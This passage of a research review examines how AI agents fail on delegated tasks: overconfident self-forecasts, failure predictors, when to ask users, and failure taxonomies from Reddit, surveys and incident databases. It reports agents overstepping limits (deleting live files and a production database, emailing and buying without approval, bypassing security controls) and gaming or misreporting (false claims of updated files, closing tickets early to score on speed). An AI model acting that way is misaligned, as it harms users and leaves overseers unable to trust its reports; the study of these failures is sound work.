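| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
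| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Nearly all the average forecasts are far too high, and a fixed guess would have been more accurate. Giving every GPT-5.2-Codex task a 35% chance of success, the model's overall success rate, would earn a Brier score of about 0.23 (lower is better), while the best of the model's own forecasts before or after the work scored 0.31. The same holds for the other two models. Nobody knows the exact success rate beforehand, but any fixed guess between about 10% and 60% would also have beaten GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts, so even a rough track record would have predicted success better than the agent's opinion of the particular task.

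Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models separate successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. With only 100 tasks, the difference for any single model could be due to chance, though it was in the same direction for all three.

Forecasts fell during the work in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. They fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly further in the successful ones, so a user would learn very little from a drop. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first estimate and the last.

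Telling the agents to look for bugs lowered their forecasts by 12 to 15 percentage points. GPT's forecasts fell by nearly the same amount on successful patches (about 11 points) as on failed ones (about 12), and statistically rescaling its ordinary forecasts would have corrected them better. Claude's and Gemini's forecasts fell more on failed patches, as a useful warning requires, but the sample was again too small to rule out chance. Searching for bugs also roughly doubled the cost of each review, to $0.52 for GPT.

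Asking all three models whether a task would succeed did not give a reliable warning of failure. Before starting work, the models made the same forecast in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

Overconfidence appears milder in other kinds of work. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), agents designed computer hardware and then rated their own designs. They overestimated the result in 65% of the runs that allowed a comparison. Rabanser and colleagues found recent models fairly well calibrated on web questions and airline tasks. How overconfident an agent is evidently depends on the task and on how one asks, so a user can't correct for it by always subtracting forty points from the agent's estimate.

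### Training an agent to know its chances

Developers could instead train the agent to give better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, state after each action how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 for an attempt that eventually succeeds and 0 for one that fails, the basic reward for each statement is

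$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This reward is highest on average when the agent states its true chance of success, rather than a higher or lower one. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that says 30% earns 0.79 on average, and one that says 90% earns 0.43.

When the model learned from recorded attempts, its AUROC rose from near chance to 0.68 on household chores described in text (ALFWorld), 0.72 on text adventure games (TextWorld) and 0.85 on shopping in a simulated online store (WebShop). Steps in the top tenth by confidence were over four times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful attempt.

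Failed attempts tend to run long, which explains part of this result. A late step probably belongs to a failure, whatever the agent's confidence. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model on two of the three. After Hathidara statistically controlled for both, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so the model had also learned something else.

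In a second experiment, the model trained on its own live attempts at the household chores. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, but the model had mostly learned to be pessimistic. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The first three steps are a fairer test because the model can't yet infer the outcome from the length of the attempt. On those steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

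Training mainly helped the model recognise which tasks the agent would fail. On the chores, the model got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but on TextWorld it did improve at this in the first few steps. Training also made the warning come earlier. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained model always gave exactly 50% confidence at the first step, while the trained versions could already rank tasks somewhat at that point. But if a user had kept only the half of the chores with the highest early confidence, the success rate would have been about 36% with or without training.

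The gains are modest, and the agent was weak, completing only about a fifth of its chores. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model improved by a similar or smaller amount. The experiment does not show what the same training would do for a leading model, which is better able to judge but has fewer failures to learn from.

### A program that predicts failure

A separate predictor doesn't share the agent's blind spots, at least if it learns from recorded results rather than the agent's own estimates. The trained assessors described earlier, which read only the text of a question, did poorly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tried to give such an assessor better information.

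Researchers wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and working out what other people believe. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get a 4 for working out what other people believe and a 0 for arithmetic. One scale measures how much work a question involves, since ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one.

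A model's *ability* on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2. A user could understand a warning that gave this reason, and might act on it by simplifying the part that is too hard.

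To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the ratings and a measure of how easily the answer could be guessed. They used 16,108 questions and 15 language models. Averaged over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A predictor based on word statistics fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks, so the ratings carry over better.

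*Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). In *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, Microsoft claims roughly 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This may be an overstatement, because in the 2025 preprint 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar kinds of question. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were right.

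The results are less encouraging for agents. Few of the questions involved interaction or decisions that depend on earlier results, and the scales don't yet cover robots. The forecasts also got worse on new benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, possibly because the collection had too few very hard questions.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, studied agents directly, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and results from 497 combinations of model and scaffold. Their predictor used the task description, a language model's written reasoning about the task, and smaller models' uncertainty about each next word of that reasoning. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on benchmarks it had not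 trained on. If difficulty follows a bell curve, these correlations correspond to picking the harder of two tasks about 64% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

They also show that a predictor can get a good AUROC without any information about the tasks. When a test pools results from many agents, a success is more likely to come from a strong agent and a failure from a weak one. A predictor that used only each agent's strength, and gave every task the same difficulty, reached 0.715. It can't help someone who has one agent decide which tasks to keep away from it. The figures for the 18 scales don't have this particular problem because the researchers calculated them separately for each model.

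Scaffolds matter as well. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give the language model and the scaffold separate ability scores, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$, and each task a difficulty $\beta_j$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)}}$$

This allows a forecast for a combination nobody has tested, provided each part has its own record. The method doesn't work for a new model, which has no record. To estimate the difficulty of a programming task, Ge and colleagues also use the correct solution and the tests that check it. A benchmark designer has both, but a user who needs an agent to solve the task doesn't have the solution.

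An agent's success can also depend on what is on the user's computer or phone, which even a perfect reading of the task leaves out. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), six agents attempted the same phone tasks on interfaces filled with different imaginary users' content. Average success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across these users. A predictor given only "reply to the latest message from my landlord" must make the same forecast for all of them.

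A program could monitor the run instead. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes one that tracks an agent's actions and their results, and stops the run once it can predict the outcome with enough confidence. It is meant to make benchmark tests cheaper, but the same design could alert a user. The warning would have to come before the harmful step, though, and the script that deleted 48,218 files in September did so in a single step.

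### Keeping a set of plausible actions

Asking the user differs from forecasting a failure because the user's answer can prevent it. The difficulty is deciding when to ask. The clearest illustration is still an old method, KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues proposed in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

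Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability:

- A: put the plastic bowl in the microwave (0.48)
- B: put the metal bowl in the microwave (0.38)
- C: put the plastic bowl in the sink (0.09)
- D: put the metal bowl on the shelf (0.05)

KnowNo adds a fifth option, "not listed here", which this example leaves out. The robot gets its threshold for which options to consider from practice situations in which people have already marked the right action. Say there are 19 of these, and the probabilities the model gave to the *right* action, starting from the lowest, were 0.04, 0.12, 0.22, 0.30, 0.36, 0.41 and so on.

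If the owner accepts failure on 20% of requests, the threshold is the fourth-lowest of these values, 0.30. The new request is one of 20 similar situations and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its right action has a 4 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold. The robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold, acts if there is only one, and otherwise asks.

| Failure rate the owner accepts | Threshold | Options kept | What the robot does |
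|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.41 | A | Heats the plastic bowl |
| 20% | 0.30 | A, B | Asks which bowl |
| 5% | 0.04 | A, B, C, D | Asks, with four choices |

In general, if $C$ is the set of options kept and $\varepsilon$ the accepted failure rate, then

$$P(\text{right action} \in C) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model leads to larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main language model with the older GPT-3.5 in a planning test, the plans still met the target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

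The guarantee is an average over requests like the practice ones, so it doesn't give the chance of success on a particular request. A robot that is right on 95% of easy requests and 35% of confusing ones would still meet a target of 80% if three-quarters of requests were easy. The robot may also be right less than 80% of the time when it acts without asking. Suppose it asks its owner for help on 50 of 100 requests and gets all of those right. All 20 permitted failures could then fall among the other 50, so an owner who took silence as a sign that all was well would be wrong 40% of the time.

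The promise also depends on whether the owner answers correctly, the robot has a correct description of the objects in front of it, and the arm can carry out the plan. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, 87% of plans were right, against a target of 85%, but only 76% of tasks succeeded. A robot model's failure on "hot plate" would go undetected in the same way, even if the planner understood the request.

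### Too many questions or too few

When a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's partly unstated preferences, it succeeded in 74% of trials when it could ask for help through KnowNo and in 38% without any help. But with KnowNo it asked at least one question in 92% of trials, which is so often that many owners would rather sort the items themselves.

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $q$ be the cost of an interruption, $L$ the cost of a wrong action and $p$ the chance that the agent's best guess is right. If an answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

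$$(1-p)\,L > q$$

If a mistake is twice as bad as an interruption, the agent should ask the user only when its guess is more likely wrong than right. If a mistake is a hundred times as bad, it should ask unless it is at least 99% sure. KnowNo uses a single failure rate, which counts a doughnut in the wrong place the same as a metal bowl in the microwave.

The rule fits both the students who wanted their agent to ask before emailing a professor and the Operator users who disliked being constantly asked for help with slides.

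An overconfident agent will ask too rarely even if it follows the rule exactly. Suppose a mistake is four times as bad as a question, so the agent should ask whenever its chance of success, $p$, is below 75%. An agent that believes its chance is 77% will go ahead. If its real chance is 22%, like Gemini's on the programming tasks, going ahead is on average $0.78 \times 4$, or about three times, as bad as asking. Developers can make the agent ask more readily, but if it is equally confident in its good and bad guesses, it will ask more often about both.

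Software agents also have to notice when an instruction needs clarifying. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, the phone agents succeeded on 59.3% of tasks when the instructions were explicit and 40.7% when they left something implicit. Asking the user might recover some of that difference, but an agent has no reason to ask if it assumes the first plausible item on the screen is the one the user meant.

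### Facts the agent hasn't looked at

All of this assumes that an agent can tell when it lacks a fact, and sometimes it can. One of Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was that it might not know the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, the software underneath the browser. It didn't have the name, but the task made clear that it would need one, so this would have been a good time to ask. After seeing a tidy patch, the model raised its forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

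In another case, the missing fact was in the project, and the agent found it when instructed to look for bugs. A patch for a library catalogue added a new identifier to the list of data to fetch. In the ordinary review, the agent gave the patch an 85% chance of success. In the bug-finding review, it read further, found that a later part of the program would leave the identifier out of the result, and lowered the estimate to 25%. This patch failed too.

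An agent can't warn its user about a missing fact when nothing in view points to it. If the robot's camera software misses the plastic bowl at the back of the counter, the planner receives a description that lists only the metal one. "Put the bowl in the microwave" is then unambiguous to the planner, and the robot heats the metal bowl without asking. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

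Better calibration wouldn't help either. An agent can base its forecast only on what it has seen, so it must give the same forecast in situations that look identical to it. Suppose that 2% of test copies contain hidden links to live files, and that the agent always deletes the live files in those cases. If it hasn't checked for links, its best forecast for every copy is a 98% chance that the live files will be safe. That forecast is right across many users, but the one in fifty whose live files are about to be deleted sees the same 98% as everyone else. A separate predictor trained on thousands of past runs might estimate the 2% more accurately, but it still couldn't identify which copies contain the links.

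Krsteski and Meyer use this limit to find broken benchmark tasks. They treat a failure rate far higher than the task description would suggest as a sign of a hidden fault, such as a task that is impossible in the environment provided. The method is sensible, but it works only after agents have failed.

The remedy is for the agent to check before it acts, but it needs a reason to check in the right place. Developers can supply one for accidents that have happened before, such as a rule that the agent must list any links in a folder before it deletes the contents. Asking the user is a weaker remedy, because the user may not know the relevant fact either. PocketOS didn't know how much its access token allowed, so the company might well have said yes if the agent had asked to use it.

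## How failures are collected and measured

Developers can write a rule about hidden links only after they hear of an accident involving one. They learn about failures from benchmarks, users' complaints, surveys, incident databases and laboratory studies. Each source misses some failures, so a failure can look common in one source and hardly appear in another.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
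|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | How often an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks | Whether a user would have objected to how the agent worked |
| User reports | Kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for | How often they happen, or failures that nobody noticed |
| Surveys with scenarios | Which failures people say they have met, and how they judge them | What the same people would notice during a real run |
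| Incident databases | That a harmful failure has happened, and sometimes how | Failure rates, or everyday annoyances |
| Laboratory studies with staged errors | How people react to a known error | How often agents make that error |

Researchers who run a benchmark know how many runs they started, so they can calculate a failure rate. Nobody has that number for complaints and incident records. The number of reports about one kind of failure $j$ is roughly

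$$R_j = N\, f_j\, d_j\, w_j$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $f_j$ the share of runs in which the failure happens, $d_j$ the chance that the user detects it, and $w_j$ the chance that a user who detects it writes about it. As an invented example, take 100,000 runs. In 2% of them the agent quietly changes a file it shouldn't have touched. Users detect a tenth of these changes and post about 1% of those, which makes two posts. In 0.5% of runs the agent gets stuck in a loop. Every user notices and 2% post, which makes ten posts. The loop is four times rarer but gets five times as much attention.

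### Complaints on Reddit

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. One researcher read posts from each community until she had found 15 that described a delegation failure. The team sorted these 120 posts into categories, then used a language model, GPT-5.1, to search larger samples for kinds of failure that the categories didn't cover. The search added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups.

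GPT-5.1 also classified the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Those posts make up 2.7% of the collection, but this isn't a failure rate, because the collection also includes tutorials, product news and success stories. On 95 posts that two researchers labelled by hand, 95% of the model's labels were right, but it found only 66% of the failures. The model had already flagged most of those 95 posts, so it may have missed a larger share of the failures in the whole collection.

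| Group | Share of failures | Example from a post |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | An agent called a language model for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have done |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | A user approved a plan, and the agent did something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | An agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | A user wanted only advice, but the agent began rewriting the text |
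| Social norm violation | 6.8% | An agent gave wrong answers with complete confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | An agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | An agent scored on speed closed support tickets before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed |

Four of the 23 categories account for half of the failures. The largest, at 15.4%, is *unbounded or idle execution*, in which the agent keeps running without making progress. *Instruction violation* (13.0%) means ignoring an explicit instruction, and *execution deviation* (11.5%) means departing from an agreed plan or an expected procedure. In *execution misrepresentation* (10.3%), the agent gives a false account of what it did. The next largest categories are wasteful use of time or money (9.1%) and work outside the task (7.5%).

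Some groups contain opposite failures. Autonomy boundary failures include acting without permission (4.2%) and asking when the agent should have gone ahead (1.2%). Termination failures include continuing too long and stopping too early. A user who expects a failure from one of these groups therefore still doesn't know which of the opposite failures to expect.

The mix of failures also changed during the 18 months. Adherence failures fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of the total, while the share of termination and resource failures grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now give them longer jobs. That may be right, but shares add up to 100%, so a fall in one group's share raises the others' even if those failures have not become more frequent.

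### What users remember and what they have met

In July and August 2026, the same team surveyed 73 people who often delegate tasks to agents. Participants first described an occasion when an agent hadn't worked as expected. The team then showed each person five of the 23 categories, each with a scenario of about 150 words that GPT-5.1 had written from the Reddit posts. For each category, participants reported whether they had experienced that failure and rated, on five-point scales, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate similar tasks again. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

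Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific delegation failure, and their stories covered 14 categories. When shown scenarios, at least one person per category said they had encountered it. For example, 13 of 16 people had encountered *over-positivity*, such as needless flattery or apology, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

The researchers compared these lists using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The number of people who had encountered a category had a correlation of −0.06 with how often people recalled it and 0.03 with its Reddit count. Someone who predicts an agent's failures from memory, or from other people's complaints online, may therefore prepare for the wrong ones.

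This is weaker evidence of poor memory than it seems. The opening question asked for only one occasion, and the 36 stories average fewer than two for each of the 23 categories. People asked what went wrong also tend to pick something that spoiled the work, which flattery rarely does. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.06 across 23 categories is compatible with a true value from about −0.46 to 0.36. The figures for single categories are also rough. If 8 of 16 raters have met a failure, the true share among similar users could be from 28% to 72%.

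The survey also misses failures that people never noticed. Most raters had encountered an agent that wrongly agreed with them (15 of 17) or was overconfident (13 of 17), which users can see in its replies. Only 5 of 17 had encountered one that bypassed a security control, and 1 of 14 had encountered one that exposed private information. Across the categories, more people tended to have encountered the failures that were rated easier to notice (a correlation of 0.46). Agents might rarely bypass security controls, or users might rarely find out when they do.

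### Severe failures and hidden ones

Participants tended to rate severe failures as harder to notice, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. Bypassing security controls and exposing information had the highest severity ratings, at 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5. Misstating which tools the agent has was rated 1.8, and asking too many questions was rated 1.9. If these ratings are accurate, users are less likely to notice the failures that could harm them more.

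People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than people who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. The study's design may explain these differences, so they don't establish that experience teaches people to spot failures and take them calmly. People who had experienced a failure rated their own most recent case, while the others rated an imagined one. Nobody can report a case they didn't notice, so the real cases were bound to seem easier to notice. Mittal and colleagues also recruited frequent users, so anyone who gave up on agents after a serious failure was unlikely to be in the sample.

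The same difference could explain part of the link between severity and noticeability (−0.61). When few people have encountered a category of failure, most of its ratings come from people who are imagining it, and they rate failures as both more serious and harder to notice. For example, 13 of the 14 people who rated exposure of information hadn't encountered it. People may also consider a failure severe because they expect to miss it. To find out what users notice, researchers would have to give them runs with known failures and see which ones they catch.

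Most participants worked in technical jobs, 45% of them in software engineering and 32% in research. One said they compared every changed line of code before accepting it and no longer trusted the agent's summary. Someone whose agent sorts family photos has no such habit and may not have the tools, so ordinary users might notice far fewer failures. The Reddit communities also lean towards programming, because the researchers found hardly any active ones about agents for writing or office work.

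Changing the instructions was the most common longer-term remedy in the survey, making up 36% of those described by people who had experienced a failure. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest limiting the agent's permissions. The PocketOS losses show a weakness in relying on instructions, since both of the safeguards that failed there were instructions.

### Which failures researchers study

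A search of the research literature found 214 influential papers, surveys, benchmarks, workshops and similar signs of an organised field, which Mittal and colleagues used to score research on each category of failure from 0 to 3. Research tended to be less developed for failures that more people had encountered (correlation −0.46). For example, 11 of 17 raters had encountered idle execution, but the search found only three papers on how to prevent it, none of which studied an agent acting for a user.

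The score depends first on how close the research comes to that setting, then on whether the field has its own workshops or conferences. Overconfidence has the most entries of any category, 23, and its own workshop and tutorial, but it scores low because none of that work studies delegation. The −0.46 therefore suggests that researchers have seldom studied common failures in agents working on someone's behalf, which only 20 of the 214 entries do. It doesn't show that they ignore these failures altogether. The uncertainty is large here too, with plausible values from about −0.73 to −0.06. A rare failure can also deserve a lot of research if it does great harm, as the researchers point out about leaks of private information.

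### Leaving out plain inability

The taxonomy excludes failures caused by a lack of ability, such as not solving a coding problem, as well as outages and slow service. In the programming test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex failed 65 of 100 tasks. If it had followed its instructions and reported honestly each time, none of those would count as delegation failures. Benchmarks mostly measure ability, so the failures they record for an agent may overlap very little with its delegation failures.

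No study seems to have redone the count with inability included, but some of the effects can be calculated. The 23 categories would keep their order, but their shares would shrink. If inability were as frequent as all the others together, idle execution would fall from 15.4% of failures to 7.7%. The correlation between frequency and research attention could weaken from −0.46 to about −0.3 if inability were added as a single category and ranked first on both. The effect on the link between severity and noticeability is harder to guess, because some inability failures are easy to notice, such as an agent admitting it can't open a file, while others are harder to notice, such as a miscalculated tax bill.

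The exclusion makes sense for studying how agents behave with the authority they have, but someone deciding whether to hand over a task needs to predict both kinds of failure. How a failure is classified also depends on what the agent reports. An agent that can't fix a bug and says so has shown inability, but the same run becomes misrepresentation if the agent claims to have fixed it.

### Regret after a good result

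Users can also regret an action they wouldn't have authorised even though the agent made no error, which Pochampally and colleagues call *delegation regret*. It differs from the confusion that earlier researchers observed in pilots, who sometimes didn't understand what the cockpit automation had just done, whereas the students whose agent emailed a professor understood what had happened.

All 20 students objected in their comments that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have stopped for a review, an objection the agent could hardly have predicted from the instruction. In another task, 8 of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, although the schedule was useful.

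The result wasn't as good as the definition suggests. Students rated the email task 3.70 out of 5 for success, the lowest of the five tasks, while the others scored between 4.30 and 4.80. Some may have disliked the email itself or marked it down because they hadn't seen it before it was sent. Their unanimous objection is also less striking because the form asked them to name the most confusing or risky part of each task. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with a single agent that sends emails without approval. But the students knew that the email went to a test account, and they might have minded more if a real professor had received it.

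### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Robot researchers often classify failures by cause. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts three classes that the psychologist James Reason used for human error. In a *slip*, the plan is right but the movement fails, as when a gripper stays closed and pushes a bottle along the table. In a *lapse*, the robot starts with the right plan but loses it, for example by freezing halfway. In a *mistake*, the plan is wrong, so the robot may smoothly pick up the wrong object.

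In the study, 326 people watched online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. They didn't know that a person was steering the arm and staging the errors. Before each video, viewers bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −5 to 5. The table shows how much the average score changed after one video of a failure.

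| What viewers saw | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Slip: the robot pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.40 |
| Lapse: the robot froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Mistake: it put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Mistake: it put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Mistake: it put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

Of the people who saw the robot throw away the thermos, 42% thought it had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. People may easily miss a failure when the robot moves smoothly towards the wrong goal, which would make mistakes harder to learn from than slips. But only about 30 people saw each failure, and the evidence that the five failures differ is weak. It fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after Violette and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

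After two more videos, both showing successes, 95% of all viewers bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. The bet was sensible, since even a robot that failed in the first video had now succeeded in two of three attempts, which is better than even odds. This doesn't show that people would trust the robot with something valuable, where they might want it to succeed 99 times in 100.

Because the researchers staged the failures, they could show many people exactly the same error and know what had gone wrong, which is impossible with Reddit posts. Staged failures can't be used to measure how often real robots slip or freeze. Viewers also couldn't step in, whereas an owner who saw the arm reach for the thermos could have called out.

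Slips, lapses and mistakes overlap only partly with the categories for software agents. A lapse is close to idle execution, and a mistake is close to a planning failure. A robot's failure to hold a slippery bottle is a slip, but Mittal and colleagues would exclude it as inability. The email to the professor fits none of the three classes, because the agent planned to send an email and sent it.

Someone repairing a robot needs to know the cause of a failure, because a closed gripper and a misidentified object require different fixes. For the person who delegates the task, it is more useful to classify failures by which expectation was broken, because this shows what to guard against. Neither the cause nor the broken expectation can be inferred from the other. A thermos may end up in the trash because the robot mistook it for a bottle or because it dropped the thermos while moving it aside,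 and the owner would have the same objection in both cases. The same cause can also break different expectations, since losing an early instruction might lead one agent to go beyond its task and another to redo finished work.

Knowing the cause also helps predict the next failure. A robot that mistakes flasks for bottles is likely to do so again when both are on the table, and one with a weak grip may drop anything smooth. But owners often can't tell the cause by watching. In the video study, 29% of viewers disagreed with the researchers about whether the robot had trouble physically moving the bottle, mostly because they mistook a freeze or a wrong choice for a physical problem.

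### What incident databases record

Public databases of harm from AI now include many incidents involving agents. The AI Incident Database has entries for agents that broke into other organisations' systems and agents that deleted files. Its page *AI agent system users* summarises a report by the investor Matt Shumer, who lost most of his Mac's home directory in July 2026. The summary gives the product, its high-autonomy mode and the cleanup task he had assigned.

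Some entries are less helpful about causes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. It doesn't mention the access token that made the deletion possible, so someone looking for permission failures could miss it.

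The databases also differ in how much one entry covers. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a single entry for losses that several developers reported, whereas Shumer's loss has its own entry in the other database. The number of entries therefore doesn't show how many people were affected.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) compares what the general databases require. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for autonomy and causes. The OECD monitor and AIAAIC, another large public collection, have no required fields for how an agent's tools, autonomy and safeguards contributed to an incident. The paper's own registry has 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. It separates incidents that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible, and cases in which the agent acted from those in which a person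 acted on its output.

Even this registry has large gaps, because its sources often omit details that a user would want when trying to foresee the worst case. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked. No record establishes how much access the agent's tools had, and too few sources cover reversibility to analyse it.

The registry's percentages are easy to misread. Among generative AI systems that acted themselves, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for agents that needed approval. This looks like strong evidence for approval prompts. But nearly all the records for agents that needed approval describe weaknesses that researchers had found or demonstrated, and only two describe events in ordinary use. Kumar and colleagues accordingly warn against treating any of their counts as failure rates. (Their employer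 sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.)

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in benchmarks. It includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. InjecAgent, a security benchmark with 1,054 cases, tests only whether agents obey malicious instructions an attacker has hidden in tool results, so an agent could pass every case and still delete the wrong folder during an ordinary cleanup.

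Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, gathered 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They define agents broadly, and in 453 of the incidents the user took part at every step, as with a chatbot or a voice assistant. In the most common kind, with 261 incidents, the agent did more than the user had asked or accessed information the user hadn't expected it to. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. All 12 kinds occurred both when users took part at every step and when agents worked largely alone.

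Their checks show that such collections are incomplete. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both databases. The researchers also examined 280 of the records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies that they missed about 230 in total. None of the 23 required a new category, so their list of categories is probably more complete than their counts. Incident reports also seldom include whether the user had to approve actions or whether the agent ran in the background, so other users can't easily tell whether their own set-up would fail in the same way.

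The record also depends on what companies disclose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's total may be higher because it published more about its agents, so the two totals don't reliably show whose agents fail more often. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept private or never detected.

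## How failures are explained to users

A user may hear about a failure before the task, while the agent is working, or afterwards. The information might help them predict the next failure, or it might only make them feel better about this one. If a robot drops a wet plate, a note that its gripper can't hold wet china would help the user predict the next failure, while an apology would probably only make them feel better.

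Bansal and colleagues list twelve problems in communication between people and agents. The examples here apply their list to cases and scenarios described earlier.

| Direction | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to user | What can the agent do? | A text box accepts a request to fillet a salmon |
| Agent to user | What is it about to do? | An agent emailed a professor before the student had seen the text |
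| Agent to user | What is it doing now? | Operator froze without an error message |
| Agent to user | Were there side effects? | Clearing out a test copy deleted the live files |
| Agent to user | Was the goal achieved? | An agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one |
| User to agent | What should the agent achieve? | "By date" meant the dates on the letters |
| User to agent | Which preferences should it respect? | The user wanted to keep the original photos |
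| User to agent | What should it do differently next time? | The student wants to preview every email from now on |
| Both | How can the user verify what it did? | Sorted folders come with no test to pass |
| Both | How can its behaviour seem consistent? | The same request gives different results |
| Both | How much detail is right? | Important steps disappeared in long logs |
| Both | Which past interactions matter? | A summary dropped the instruction about tax papers |

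The list draws on the researchers' experience of building agents and on earlier literature, so it doesn't show how often each problem causes trouble. Solving one problem can make another worse. For example, users need detail to verify what an agent did, but too much detail makes verification exhausting.

### Before the task

Developers of AI systems often publish a *system card*, a document describing a system's tests and risks. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each of 30 prominent software agents, as of the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because it doesn't cover the agent's scaffold.

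Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight. Manus, one of the two agents that Shome and colleagues gave to first-time users, had information on one.

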